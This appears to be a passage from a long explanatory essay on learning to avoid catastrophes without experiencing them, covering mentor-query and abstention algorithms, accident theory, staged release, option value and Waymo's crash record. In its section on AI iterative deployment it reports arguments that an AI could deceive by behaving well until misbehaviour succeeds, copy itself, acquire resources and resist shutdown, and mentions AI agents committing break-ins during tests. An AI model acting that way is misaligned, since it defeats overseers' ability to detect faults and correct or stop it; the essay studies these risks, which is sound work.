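The proof divides the possible situations into f equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and an answer about one section gives no information about the others. Local generalization limits the risk of the wrong action to L/(2f), and to half that on average.

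With a million steps, 10,000 sections, 1,000 questions and an L of 1, the learner asks no questions in at least 9,000 sections and can only guess there. It guesses wrong at about 450,000 steps, with an average risk of 1 in 40,000 each time. Its chance of surviving is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000, whereas the mentor would certainly have survived.

To avoid this result, researchers have to assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of situations for which the class includes every possible way of choosing between two actions in each. In the example it is 10,000, one for each section. For rules of the form "brake if the obstacle is closer than x metres" it is 1, because no such rule brakes at 40 metres but not at 20.

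### Three reductions and the cost of dimension

With a simple enough class, Plaut and colleagues reach their guarantee through three *reductions*, each of which turns a solution to an easier problem into a solution to a harder one:

1. Known algorithms make very few mistakes if they hear the correct action after every prediction. If such an algorithm hears it at only about k random steps out of T, its limit on mistakes rises by a factor of roughly T/k.
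2. The familiarity check then makes these mistakes less dangerous. The learner acts alone only near a state where the mentor chose the same action, so each mistake adds at most Lε to the risk of catastrophe.
3. An algorithm that keeps the total added risk below R, for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization, has a regret of at most (T + 1) × R. The definition can include any departure from the mentor's course, and a departure costs at most one point at each later step.

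Suppose that n numbers describe each state. Plaut and colleagues set k to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and ε to T^(−1/(n+1)). Apart from constants and logarithms, regret and questions then both grow in proportion to

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

The exponent is always below 1, so both averages go to zero, but in high dimensions they do so extremely slowly. For a million steps, with L = 1 and constants and logarithms ignored, the formulas give:

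| Dimensions (n) | Questions | Mistakes | Added risk per mistake | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 32 | 0.1% | 3% |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 5 | 316,000 | 3 | 10% | 32% |
| 10 | 534,000 | 2 | 28% | 53% |

The number of stored states needed to cover an n-dimensional space at spacing ε grows as (1/ε)ⁿ. With ten dimensions, the learner would need 10³³ steps to bring its average regret down to 3%. To keep the number of questions down, designers have to let the learner treat more distant states as familiar, and a single mistake can then carry a 28% risk. Plaut and colleagues suggest starting with a set of recordings so that the mentor doesn't have to cover the whole space by answering questions.

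### Learners that can outperform their mentors

This guarantee only brings the learner close to its mentor's performance. Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) had already shown that a learner can approach the best possible performance with a much weaker adviser. The adviser must never take an action that destroys long-term value and must have at least a small chance of taking an optimal action in every state. An adviser who picks at random among the safe actions would meet both conditions.

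Kosoy's learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the adviser's behaviour. It picks one at random, weighted by their current probabilities, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a fixed number of steps. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take that action in that state under every hypothesis it still considers credible. If so, the action is safe, provided the true hypothesis is still among them, because the adviser takes only safe actions. If not, the learner lets the adviser act for that step and learns from what happens.

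If H is roughly the number of future steps the learner considers, regret grows as H^¾ and the number of delegated steps as H^¼. For an H of one million, ignoring constants, the average regret is 3% with about 32 delegated steps. But the limit on regret also grows with the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5, so with ten hypotheses the limit on average regret reaches 100% and guarantees nothing. The proof also requires a finite number of states, whereas Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many.

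Cohen and colleagues wanted a guarantee for every environment that a computer program could describe. Their learner, Mentee, asks when it expects to learn a lot from the mentor. It assigns a probability w to each combination of an environment and a mentor's policy. If watching the mentor for several steps changes these probabilities to w′, the information gain is

Σ w′ log(w′/w)

Mentee is more likely to let the mentor act when it expects to gain more information by doing so. When it doesn't defer, it takes the action with the highest expected reward. Its initial uncertainty is finite, so it can gain only a finite amount of information, and its probability of deferring goes to zero. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position.

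Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid with hidden traps. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee deferred on about 6.7% of steps and earned more on average than the mentor, while three learners designed for asymptotic optimality explored until they fell into traps.

Letting the mentor act can be safer than letting them veto the learner's actions. Cohen and colleagues point out that a person may never carry out some complicated, dangerous sequence of actions, yet fail to recognise the danger when a machine begins it. But they guarantee only that Mentee *explores* as safely as its mentor. When Mentee acts on its own beliefs, it can still enter a trap, and neither the long-run comparison nor asymptotic optimality would count this as a failure.

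### Declining to act without a mentor

Giving every deployed system a human mentor may be impractical. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies a learner that has nobody to ask but can always *abstain*. At each step, the learner receives an input x and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or *commits*, meaning it follows a policy it already has. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy is known to work at one familiar input, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs. When the learner abstains, it doesn't find out what committing would have earned.

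A single incautious trial can have infinite expected regret. Suppose that inputs at distances 2, 4, 8 and so on from the familiar one occur with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, and that committing at distance D earns 1 − D. A learner that commits at the first step whatever the input has an expected loss of

½ × 1 + ¼ × 3 + ⅛ × 7 + …

The terms approach 1, so the sum is infinite. Any one loss is finite, but no later success can offset the expected loss. Liaw and Plaut prove this for any inputs whose average distance is infinite. Waiting a fixed number of steps before the first trial doesn't help, because the danger comes from ignoring how unfamiliar the input is.

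Caution also fails if every input is far from experience. Suppose L is 1 and all the inputs in a run of 1,000 steps lie at distance 1,000 from experience. Committing might earn 1 every time or lose 999 every time, and the learner can find out which only by committing. A single trial loses 999 in the bad case, while never trying forgoes a total of 1,000 in the good case. This is a version of the Heaven or Hell problem, and no algorithm can guarantee that average regret goes to zero.

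Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm draws a trusted region around the familiar input, with a radius of ln T, and always abstains outside it. It divides the region into small cells and commits in each cell until the results show, with high confidence, that committing there does harm. For a million steps the radius is about 14, so with an L of 1 a mistake costs at most about 14 points, which the learner can make up over the rest of the run. The limit on regret is roughly

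T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × (share of inputs outside the region)

For any fixed distribution of inputs, this grows more slowly than T. But even in one dimension, and ignoring constants, the first term stays above the regret of always abstaining until about 25 million steps.

The algorithm deliberately accepts losses inside the trusted region, and Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that, in their model, any error becomes recoverable if the run is long enough. The guarantee therefore applies better to large financial losses than to deaths or trap states. The designers must also know L and how noisy the rewards are.

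### If nobody answers and stopping is dangerous

In the mentor models, the answer always arrives before the learner has to act. A program that plans a course of medication can wait an hour for a doctor, but a car that meets an unfamiliar obstacle at speed can't. A supervisor who is already watching, as in the robot experiments with human takeovers, knows what is going on, while a mentor called away from other work must first understand the situation. Calling a mentor only when needed therefore saves human time but delays the answer.

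The mentor's answer must also be good. Plaut and colleagues' learner can be about as dangerous as its mentor, and a situation that is new to the learner may be new to the mentor as well. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that if no mentor for a task is almost always safe, it may be better not to use the learner for that task. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) describes a learner that corrects an expert's answers instead of simply following them, and whose regret grows only slightly faster than √T. However, this result assumes that the loss in any one round is limited, so it doesn't cover catastrophes.

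Abstaining works only when doing nothing is safe. A program that reads X-rays can leave a difficult image to a radiologist, but a robot surgeon can't stop halfway through an operation, because the patient may be bleeding. Doing nothing is often safe only because a person is ready to take over, and in those cases the learner still needs a mentor.

### Recognising the unfamiliar

A learner that doesn't notice it is in an unfamiliar situation will neither ask for help nor abstain. Plaut and colleagues assume that the learner can measure the distance between states perfectly, which they compare to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. They call building such a detector a major open problem and consider their algorithm not ready for practical use.

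The right measure of distance depends on the task. Plaut and colleagues compare 3 mm and 3.1 mm spots on an X-ray. These usually carry similar risks of cancer, but if the risk rose abruptly above 3 mm, the learner would need a description of the images that placed the two spots far apart. A description that leaves out something important can make a new situation look familiar.

A false alarm leads to one unnecessary question, but if the detector misses an unfamiliar situation, the learner acts without any limit on the risk. This is because the limit of Lε applies only near a state where the mentor has chosen the same action. A detector that misses 1% of unfamiliar situations would let the learner act alone in about 10 out of every 1,000, and any of these could be fatal.

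## Fifth view: allow small failures and recover from them

None of the methods described so far prevents every failure. A simulator may leave out a type of crash, a supervisor may react too late, and a detector may miss an unfamiliar situation. Designers can therefore also prepare for the failures that still happen. They can limit the damage from each failure, make sure somebody notices it, and keep a way to restore the earlier state. Software companies do this when they release a new version to a few users first and withdraw it if it causes problems.

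The main advantage is that designers don't need to know in advance what will go wrong. A safe set, a cautious policy and a competent mentor all depend on someone already knowing the dangers, and when a technology is new, it might be that no one does.

### Wildavsky's case against "trial without error"

On 28 March 1979, more than half of a reactor's core melted at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania. Four days later, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky wrote a letter to *American Scientist*, *Trial Without Error* (1979), defending his view that refusing every risk is the greatest risk. He used "trial without error" to mean a rule that forbids any new activity unless somebody can guarantee that it will do no harm.

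He argued that nobody can give that guarantee for something new, so the rule would have stopped the steam engine as well as nuclear power. The first models of a machine are rarely reliable. Machines become safer because people use them and correct the faults they find, so a society that permits fewer trials leaves more faults uncorrected. Guarding against every conceivable danger also uses up resources that people will need when an unforeseen danger arrives.

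Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* (1988) presents this as a choice between two strategies. *Anticipation* means predicting dangers and preventing them. *Resilience* is "the capacity to cope with unanticipated dangers after they have become manifest" (quoted in Hidden Cove's *Carrying the Fire*). Aaron and Adam Wildavsky explain on Econlib that anticipation works only if people know what the harm will be, how likely it is and how to prevent it without making things worse. Resilience requires general resources, such as wealth, knowledge and good communications, which help against many different dangers.

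Their evidence is mostly that people in rich, industrialised countries live longer. This fits the argument but doesn't establish it, because those countries also have a lot of safety regulation. The argument also leaves open who should bear the losses. Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a review of the book, describes many people making small forays into the unknown. Some of them "come to grief", and society learns from their experience.

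Wildavsky still wanted people to anticipate and guard against the most likely and most dangerous possibilities, and to deal with the rest as they arose. He compared the refusal of risk to a gangster film in which a man is told that his first mistake will be his last. He meant this as a parody, but some organisations do work under that condition.

### Organisations that cannot learn from disasters

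In the 1980s, researchers at Berkeley, where Wildavsky also taught, noticed that some organisations ran dangerous technology with far fewer accidents than expected. They studied air traffic control, an electricity company and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini described the puzzle in *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991). Theories of organisations assumed that people learn by trial and error, but in these organisations the first error might be so serious that there would be no further trials.

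Researchers call them *high-reliability organisations*. According to *Organizing for Reliability*, they have different lines of authority for normal, busy and emergency periods, train constantly, and treat safety as a goal at every level. They learn from small errors and from exercises.

A good record is weak evidence that an organisation is safe. The delivery robot's first trips through the crowd would probably have shown no sign of danger either. The researchers also chose these organisations partly for their good records, so some may simply have been lucky.

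### Perrow and the failures nobody foresees

The sociologist Charles Perrow drew a bleaker conclusion from Three Mile Island. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he argued that certain systems will eventually have a serious accident, however hard people try to prevent it. These systems have two properties:

- *Interactive complexity* means that the parts affect one another in ways that operators cannot easily see or predict.
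- *Tight coupling* means that there is little slack or delay between steps, so a failure spreads before anyone can stop it.

A university is complex but loosely coupled, because it can replace an absent teacher or delay a decision. A dam is tightly coupled, but its workings are simple. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled.

*Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia article on normal accident theory, explains that four failures combined at Three Mile Island. Three of them had happened before, and the operators could easily have handled any of the four separately. Together they produced readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made things worse by following their training. Engineers cannot test every combination of failures in advance, because even a plant with only 100 parts has about 3.9 million possible sets of four.

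Adding safeguards doesn't necessarily help, because it makes the system more complex. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

Perrow therefore agreed with Wildavsky that no design can eliminate failure, but he recommended a different policy. If a technology could kill hundreds of people at once when it failed, he thought society should abandon it, cut it back sharply or redesign it so that failures cannot spread. Wildavsky preferred to keep nuclear power as one of several energy sources, so that the failure of any one would be tolerable. He would have limited it only if it had threatened to dominate the energy supply.

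Perrow's theory explains fewer disasters than one might expect. *Accidents, Normal* acknowledges that Chernobyl, the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and the 1984 gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, all resulted from large, avoidable mistakes. High-reliability researchers would expect better training and management to prevent such accidents. But the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against accidents and near misses with US nuclear weapons, and found Perrow's fitted better. The organisations involved often failed to learn from their accidents because their own interests interfered.

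Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) were dissatisfied with how the two camps had conducted this debate. The theories are partly compatible. For example, air traffic control, a standard example of high reliability, became more loosely coupled when controllers could keep aircraft further apart and on narrow routes, which is the kind of redesign Perrow recommended.

### Staged release and rollback

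*Staged release* limits how many people a new product can harm before its makers learn of a fault. Suppose a company with a million users first gives a new version to 1% of them. A fault that harms one user in 1,000 will then harm about 10 people instead of 1,000. But if a fault harms only one user in a million, the first stage has a 99% chance of missing it. The company must also wait long enough between stages for any harm to appear.

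For a released product, rollback means switching back to the old version. This restores the software but doesn't undo payments the new version has made or messages it has sent. Rollback also works only while the makers control the product. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, a program that generates text, in four sizes over about nine months, starting with the smallest. People could download and keep each version, so OpenAI could have withheld the larger ones but not recalled those already released.

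In finance, small losses are also disproportionately easier to recover from. An investor who loses a share L of a fund must then earn a return of

L / (1 − L)

to get back to the starting point. That is 11% after a loss of 10%, but 100% after a loss of half the fund.

### Learning from near misses

Disasters usually require several things to go wrong at once, so near misses are much more common. After Bhopal, the US government counted 17 chemical releases in the United States over 20 years with the same catastrophic potential. None became a catastrophe, because other conditions were missing, such as a large population nearby that had no warning.

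In October 1974, a United Airlines crew descended too early on the approach to Washington and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake, and all 92 people on board died. According to AOPA, an association of pilots, the US Aviation Safety Reporting System grew out of the investigation of the crash, which found that organisations were not sharing information.

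The system began in 1976. It had to persuade people to report their own mistakes to a government that could punish them for those mistakes, so its designers separated reporting from punishment:

- The space agency NASA receives the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked it to do so because its own power to punish pilots would have discouraged trust, as AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains.
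- NASA keeps the identities of the people who report confidential.
- A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within 10 days can avoid the penalty. The finding of a violation still stands, according to the law firm Shackelford.
- The waiver does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents.

Anyone may report, including mechanics and cabin crew. NASA's staff analyse the reports and share what they learn through alerts, a database, newsletters and research studies, according to the *ASRS Program Briefing*. The system now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total, according to NASA's newsletter *CALLBACK*.

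Because reporting is voluntary, these numbers don't measure how dangerous flying is. A rise in reports may mean more hazards or that more people are willing to report them. Near misses can also mislead investigators. If they find conditions A and B after an accident, they tend to blame A and B without checking how many other plants had both without an accident. A missing condition C may have made the difference. Reports of individual failures may also not reveal a dangerous combination. Operators had already seen three of the four failures at Three Mile Island.

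### What waiting is worth

A decision-maker can wait for more information instead of running a small trial. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 how to value the option to wait. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) gives the simplest version, in which someone must choose between developing a piece of land now and putting off the decision.

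Suppose that building now pays 10 at once. Later the project will bring either a gain of 40 or a loss of 60, with equal probability, and by then the owner will know which. An owner who waits gives up the 10 but can build only if the gain is coming. The expected values are:

| Choice | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | ½ × 40 + ½ × 0 | 20 |
| Build now, free to undo | 10 + ½ × 40 + ½ × 0 | 30 |
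| Build now, impossible to undo | 10 + ½ × 40 − ½ × 60 | 0 |

If the owner can demolish the project for free, it is better to build immediately. Otherwise, it is better to wait, even though the possible gains and losses are the same.

In general, let θ stand for the unknown facts, B(1, θ) for the later benefit with the project and B(0, θ) for the later benefit without it. The value of keeping the choice open until θ is known is

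E[max{B(0, θ), B(1, θ)}] − max{E[B(0, θ)], E[B(1, θ)]}

The first term is the owner's expected benefit from deciding after learning θ, and the second is the expected benefit from deciding now using averages. The difference can't be negative, because the owner can always ignore new information. In the example it is 20 − 0 = 20. An analyst who used only averages would value both waiting and irreversible building at 0 and so would see no reason to prefer either, a mistake Fisher admits he has made himself.

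The result doesn't depend on the owner disliking risk, and it still allows irreversible decisions. If building paid more than 30 at once, the owner should build now even if that couldn't be undone.

But the owner gains from waiting only because the information arrives anyway. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed this. A learner facing an untried action, as in the Heaven or Hell problem, gets no information by waiting. A small trial may then be the best choice. Suppose that the owner can build 1% of the project first, and that this reveals how the rest will turn out. The expected value is

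0.1 + ½ × 40 − ½ × 0.6 = 19.8

which is almost as much as waiting for free information. This is the economic case for staged release.

### Does AI development allow a second attempt?

Researchers disagree about whether small trials can make the development of AI itself safe. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that trial and error cannot work for events that would wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, because nobody could learn from the first error and do better. People have never experienced such an event, so their instincts and institutions have not adapted to it.

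Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply this argument to AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Developers can study and correct an AI system while it is too weak to overpower them. But their methods will eventually have to work on a system that is strong enough to do so, and developers cannot test the methods under that condition beforehand. If the methods fail then, there will be no second attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot retrieve after launch. They want an international halt to developing such AI systems, much as Perrow wanted to abandon the most dangerous technologies.

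Some AI laboratories defend *iterative deployment*, in which they release increasingly capable systems and use the failures of each to improve the next. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) presents this as a way to reduce the number of situations with only "one shot to get it right". In *How We Think About Safety and Alignment* (2025), the company wrote that it expected continuous progress rather than a single leap, which would let people learn from the current system how to make the next one safe. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, also favours resilience.

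Both sides want to avoid a situation that allows only one attempt. They disagree about whether early releases meet the conditions that make a small trial worthwhile, the first of which is that the damage is limited. In the building example, a trial of 1% of the project could lose only 0.6. If it could cause the entire loss of 60, its value would fall from 19.8 to −9.9. A chatbot's wrong answers usually harm a limited number of people, and its makers can withdraw it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this to change once a system can copy itself, acquire resources and resist being switched off. Gradual progress doesn't rule this out, because small steps can still cross a threshold.

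Failures must also be visible. If the building trial looks successful whether or not the project is sound, the owner will always go ahead, and the value is again −9.9. Defenders of iterative deployment argue that real users expose faults that laboratory tests miss. Yudkowsky and Soares object that a system with harmful goals may behave well until misbehaviour would succeed, so early releases might not reveal the most serious fault. People discovered the break-ins that AI agents committed during tests in 2026, but nobody knows how many failures went undiscovered.

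Finally, the lessons must carry over to stronger systems. If each system closely resembles the one before, a correction that works on one will probably work on the next. But some safety methods work only because the system is weak. For example, a person can check a program's work only while they can understand it. Researchers can partly test whether lessons carry over by correcting a fault in one system and checking whether the correction still works in a stronger one. But they would have to build the first system able to overpower people before they could test it this way. A halt would remove the danger of building such a system, but it would be useful in Arrow and Fisher's sense only if researchers could learn what they need from theory and weaker systems in the meantime.

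## Autonomous driving: can rare crashes be learned without causing them?

Developers of driverless cars put all five views into practice. They train the cars in simulators and on recordings of human drivers, restrict them to certain roads, let them request advice from remote staff, and release them city by city. The best-documented fleet belongs to Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, and runs driverless taxis in several American cities.

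In 2013, traffic crashes in the United States killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven, or one per 92 million miles. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would need more than 7,600 years to cover that distance. A driverless car therefore cannot learn about fatal crashes by having them, and its makers struggle to show that it has learned to avoid them.

### How many miles would prove it

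Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Let F be the chance of a death per mile. The chance of covering n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the cars are no more dangerous than the benchmark, this chance must be at most 5% for a car that only just matches it:

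(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − F)

When F is tiny, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F, so n is about 3/F. If F is 1.09 per 100 million miles, n is 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. In 2016, Google's fleet had 55 vehicles and had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously.

A car half as dangerous as the average driver would also probably fail the test, since it has only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. Testers can allow for a death or two by planning a longer test. The following figures for longer tests use the same reasoning and assume that deaths occur independently.

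| Deaths allowed | Miles needed | Chance of passing at half the human death rate | Chance of passing at one-fifth of the human death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 22% | 55% |
| 1 | 435 million | 31% | 75% |
| 2 | 578 million | 39% | 87% |

Small safety improvements take many more miles to demonstrate. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet with 20% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers would need to drive 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference, and a fleet with 5% fewer would need 215 billion.

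*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that calculations of this second kind use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. For a car with 80% fewer deaths, Kalra and Paddock's formula requires only 177 million miles of driving. But an average driver has a 14% chance of covering that distance without a death, so even a perfect record would not give 95% confidence that the car is safer.

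The benchmark is also disputed. Driverless Future, a blog, argued in 2016 that testers should count fatal crashes instead of deaths, because one crash can kill several people. On its figures, this lowers the human rate by about 8% and raises the required distance to roughly 300 million miles. Another correction raises the human rate. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide. There has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo argues that researchers should compare a driverless car with the second figure, because they count each of its crashes against its own miles. American crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so the choice makes a large difference.

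### Altering recorded drives

Developers cannot wait 92 million miles for each example to learn from, so they create dangerous situations artificially. One way is to rebuild a near miss that a car has recorded. Developers recreate the scene in a simulator, change something, such as how fast a pedestrian walks or when the car brakes, and run the driving program to see whether it crashes. One near miss can provide thousands of variants.

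The recording limits how much developers can change. If the simulated car takes a different route, the recording contains no images from the new position. The recorded road users also repeat their original movements, even if the car now brakes in front of them, unless the simulator is programmed to make them react.

Recordings of good driving also contain few recoveries from mistakes. In *ChauffeurNet* (2018), the Waymo researchers Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale found that behaviour cloning could not handle complex situations even with 30 million examples. They therefore made the missing examples themselves:

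1. They took a recorded stretch of driving and shifted the car's position and direction partway through, as if the driver had drifted.
2. They computed a smooth path that led through the shifted position and back to the driver's original course. This gave the network examples of recovering.
3. Some of the altered paths hit another vehicle or left the road. The researchers added penalties for these events, so that the network would not learn to copy them.
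4. In a random share of the examples, they switched off imitation and trained the network on the other terms alone.

In outline, training made the following quantity small:

w × (difference from the example path) + (overlap with other road users) + (overlap with areas off the road)

The researchers switched imitation off by setting the weight w to zero. The penalties discouraged collisions even where no driver had demonstrated how to avoid them. The finished policy drove both a simulated car and a real one. Unlike DAgger, this method didn't require the learner to drift out of its lane first. But the researchers had to choose the mistakes, and shifting a car sideways teaches the network to steer back without teaching it what a police officer's raised hand means.

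### Making dangerous moments frequent

Dangerous events are as rare in a simulator with realistic traffic as on a real road, so most of the computing time goes to uneventful miles. Suppose that another driver cuts in dangerously in one of every 10,000 encounters, and that the car under test crashes in 2% of those cases. A tester would need 50 million encounters to see 100 crashes, but only 10,000 if the simulated drivers cut in dangerously half the time.

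The test now exaggerates the danger, so the tester multiplies each crash by a weight

w = p / q

where p is the probability of the event in real traffic and q its probability in the test. In the example, w is 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. The car crashes in 1% of the test encounters, and 0.01 × 0.0002 gives two crashes per million encounters, which is the correct rate. The test has reached it 5,000 times faster.

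Testers don't know in advance which manoeuvre is dangerous at which moment. Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained the simulated drivers to find out. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because almost every step in the training data was harmless, and the program learned nothing from it. They removed the harmless steps, joined the dangerous ones together, and trained the program only on those. They then tested a real automated car on closed tracks while feeding simulated traffic into its view of the road. The method was between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster than testing in ordinary traffic. A 1,000-fold speedup would reduce 11 billion miles of testing to 11 million.

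The estimate is only as accurate as p. If dangerous cut-ins are ten times as common as the traffic model assumes, the true crash rate is ten times the estimate. An event the model leaves out has a q of zero, so it never occurs in the test, however many miles the test runs. This is the same problem as the missing crash in a learned world model.

### Reconstructing fatal crashes

Developers can also reconstruct how each vehicle moved in a fatal crash, replace one of the drivers with their own program and rerun the scene in simulation. Waymo did this with fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its program avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver.

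The second result is more informative. A program that keeps to the speed limit and cannot be drunk will avoid crashes that began with speeding or drunkenness. Reconstructions also contain only human mistakes, so they can show that a machine avoids those but can't reveal mistakes that only a machine would make.

### Generating events that no car has met

In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, which generates driving scenes that its fleet has never encountered. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo trained Genie 3 further to produce both camera images and readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. A car can therefore practise with the same kinds of input it receives on the road.

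Engineers can use the model to make the car take a different action from the one in a recording, for example to see whether it could safely have gone ahead instead of giving way. They can also rearrange the road, the traffic lights and the other road users, or describe a scene in words. Waymo's examples of described scenes include a tornado, a lion, and a lorry facing the wrong way and blocking the road. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation.

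Waymo has not published figures showing that practice in this model makes its cars safer. One of Waymo's example scenes was a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in the water. Three months later, Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were driving into flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo may never have used that scene for training. The ability to generate floods helps only if someone thinks to use it, the simulated water behaves realistically enough, and training rewards the right response.

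### The crash record so far

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. By Waymo's own comparison, they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death. The comparison includes every crash in which someone was hurt, whoever was at fault and whether or not the victim was in the Waymo car.

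The percentages correspond to about 183 injury crashes, compared with 1,024 expected for human drivers, and three serious ones, compared with 58. Chance alone cannot explain the gap in serious crashes, even with a count as small as three. If the human figure is treated as exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%. Waymo leaves out possible serious crashes for which it could not obtain a police report, but adding three more would still leave a 90% reduction.

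Waymo adjusted the crash figures for human drivers to account for the 32% of injury crashes that it estimates people don't report, and for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It could not adjust for the time of day. Its comparison covers only surface streets because it has too few freeway miles for a separate freeway comparison. The methods have passed peer review, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation.

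In *Rise of the machines*, a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the written descriptions of crashes that companies had reported to the government from 2021 to 2024. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, so only 22% of the 736 crashes met this standard. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, over about 50 million miles.

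IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The reduction in all crashes was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, but the service there had only begun in 2024 and the sample was small. Waymo's later figures, from 21 million miles in Austin, show 84% fewer injury crashes. These figures cover only injury crashes, so they don't refute the earlier Austin result, but they make it look more like chance.

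Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. A careful driver has more control over hitting the vehicle ahead than over being hit from behind.

This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have learned to avoid most of the crashes that people have on city streets, and they clearly did not learn this by having those crashes first. It doesn't show which method was responsible, because Waymo uses many at once. The evidence also covers only one company. Other companies do not publish how far their cars drive without a human, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

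### Too few deaths to compare

At the national fatality rate that Kalra and Paddock used, about three people would have died in 271.3 million miles. If nobody had died in a crash with a Waymo car, an average driver would still have had a 5% chance of matching that record. If one person had died, the chance of an average driver doing at least as well would be 21%. The benchmark for city streets differs from the national one, but the expected number of deaths is small with either.

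Waymo says that its cars have not driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison of fatal crashes, and it includes deaths in the category of serious injury or worse. Combining them is reasonable, but it assumes that what prevents serious injuries also prevents deaths. That is usually true for human drivers, but a self-driving car might have a rare fault, such as failing to recognise road workers at night, that causes few injuries overall yet is unusually likely to kill.

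### What people learned on the road

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that its sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the impact. The program kept changing how it classified her. The safety driver, who should have taken over, had been looking at a phone. The program's designers had not provided for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although a simulation could easily have included one.

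In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then pulled over, as it was designed to do after certain collisions, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. Pulling over is normally the cautious choice, but the car did not recognise that a person was underneath it. Cruise changed the software in 950 cars, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business.

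Waymo's recent failures have mostly been near misses. The school district in Austin recorded 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses, once while a pupil was crossing the road, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. In December 2025 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars, which for a driverless fleet usually means a software update. Waymo had said that every affected car had the new software in November. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), found that most of the violations happened after that, and in November 2026 it began to examine whether the update was adequate. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

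Waymo's failures at freeway road works followed a similar pattern. The company paused its freeway service in May 2026 after its cars had driven into construction zones, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 of them. It returned to the freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo's cars then entered closed lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November, and three more times on 9 November. Two days later California barred the cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips elsewhere in the country.

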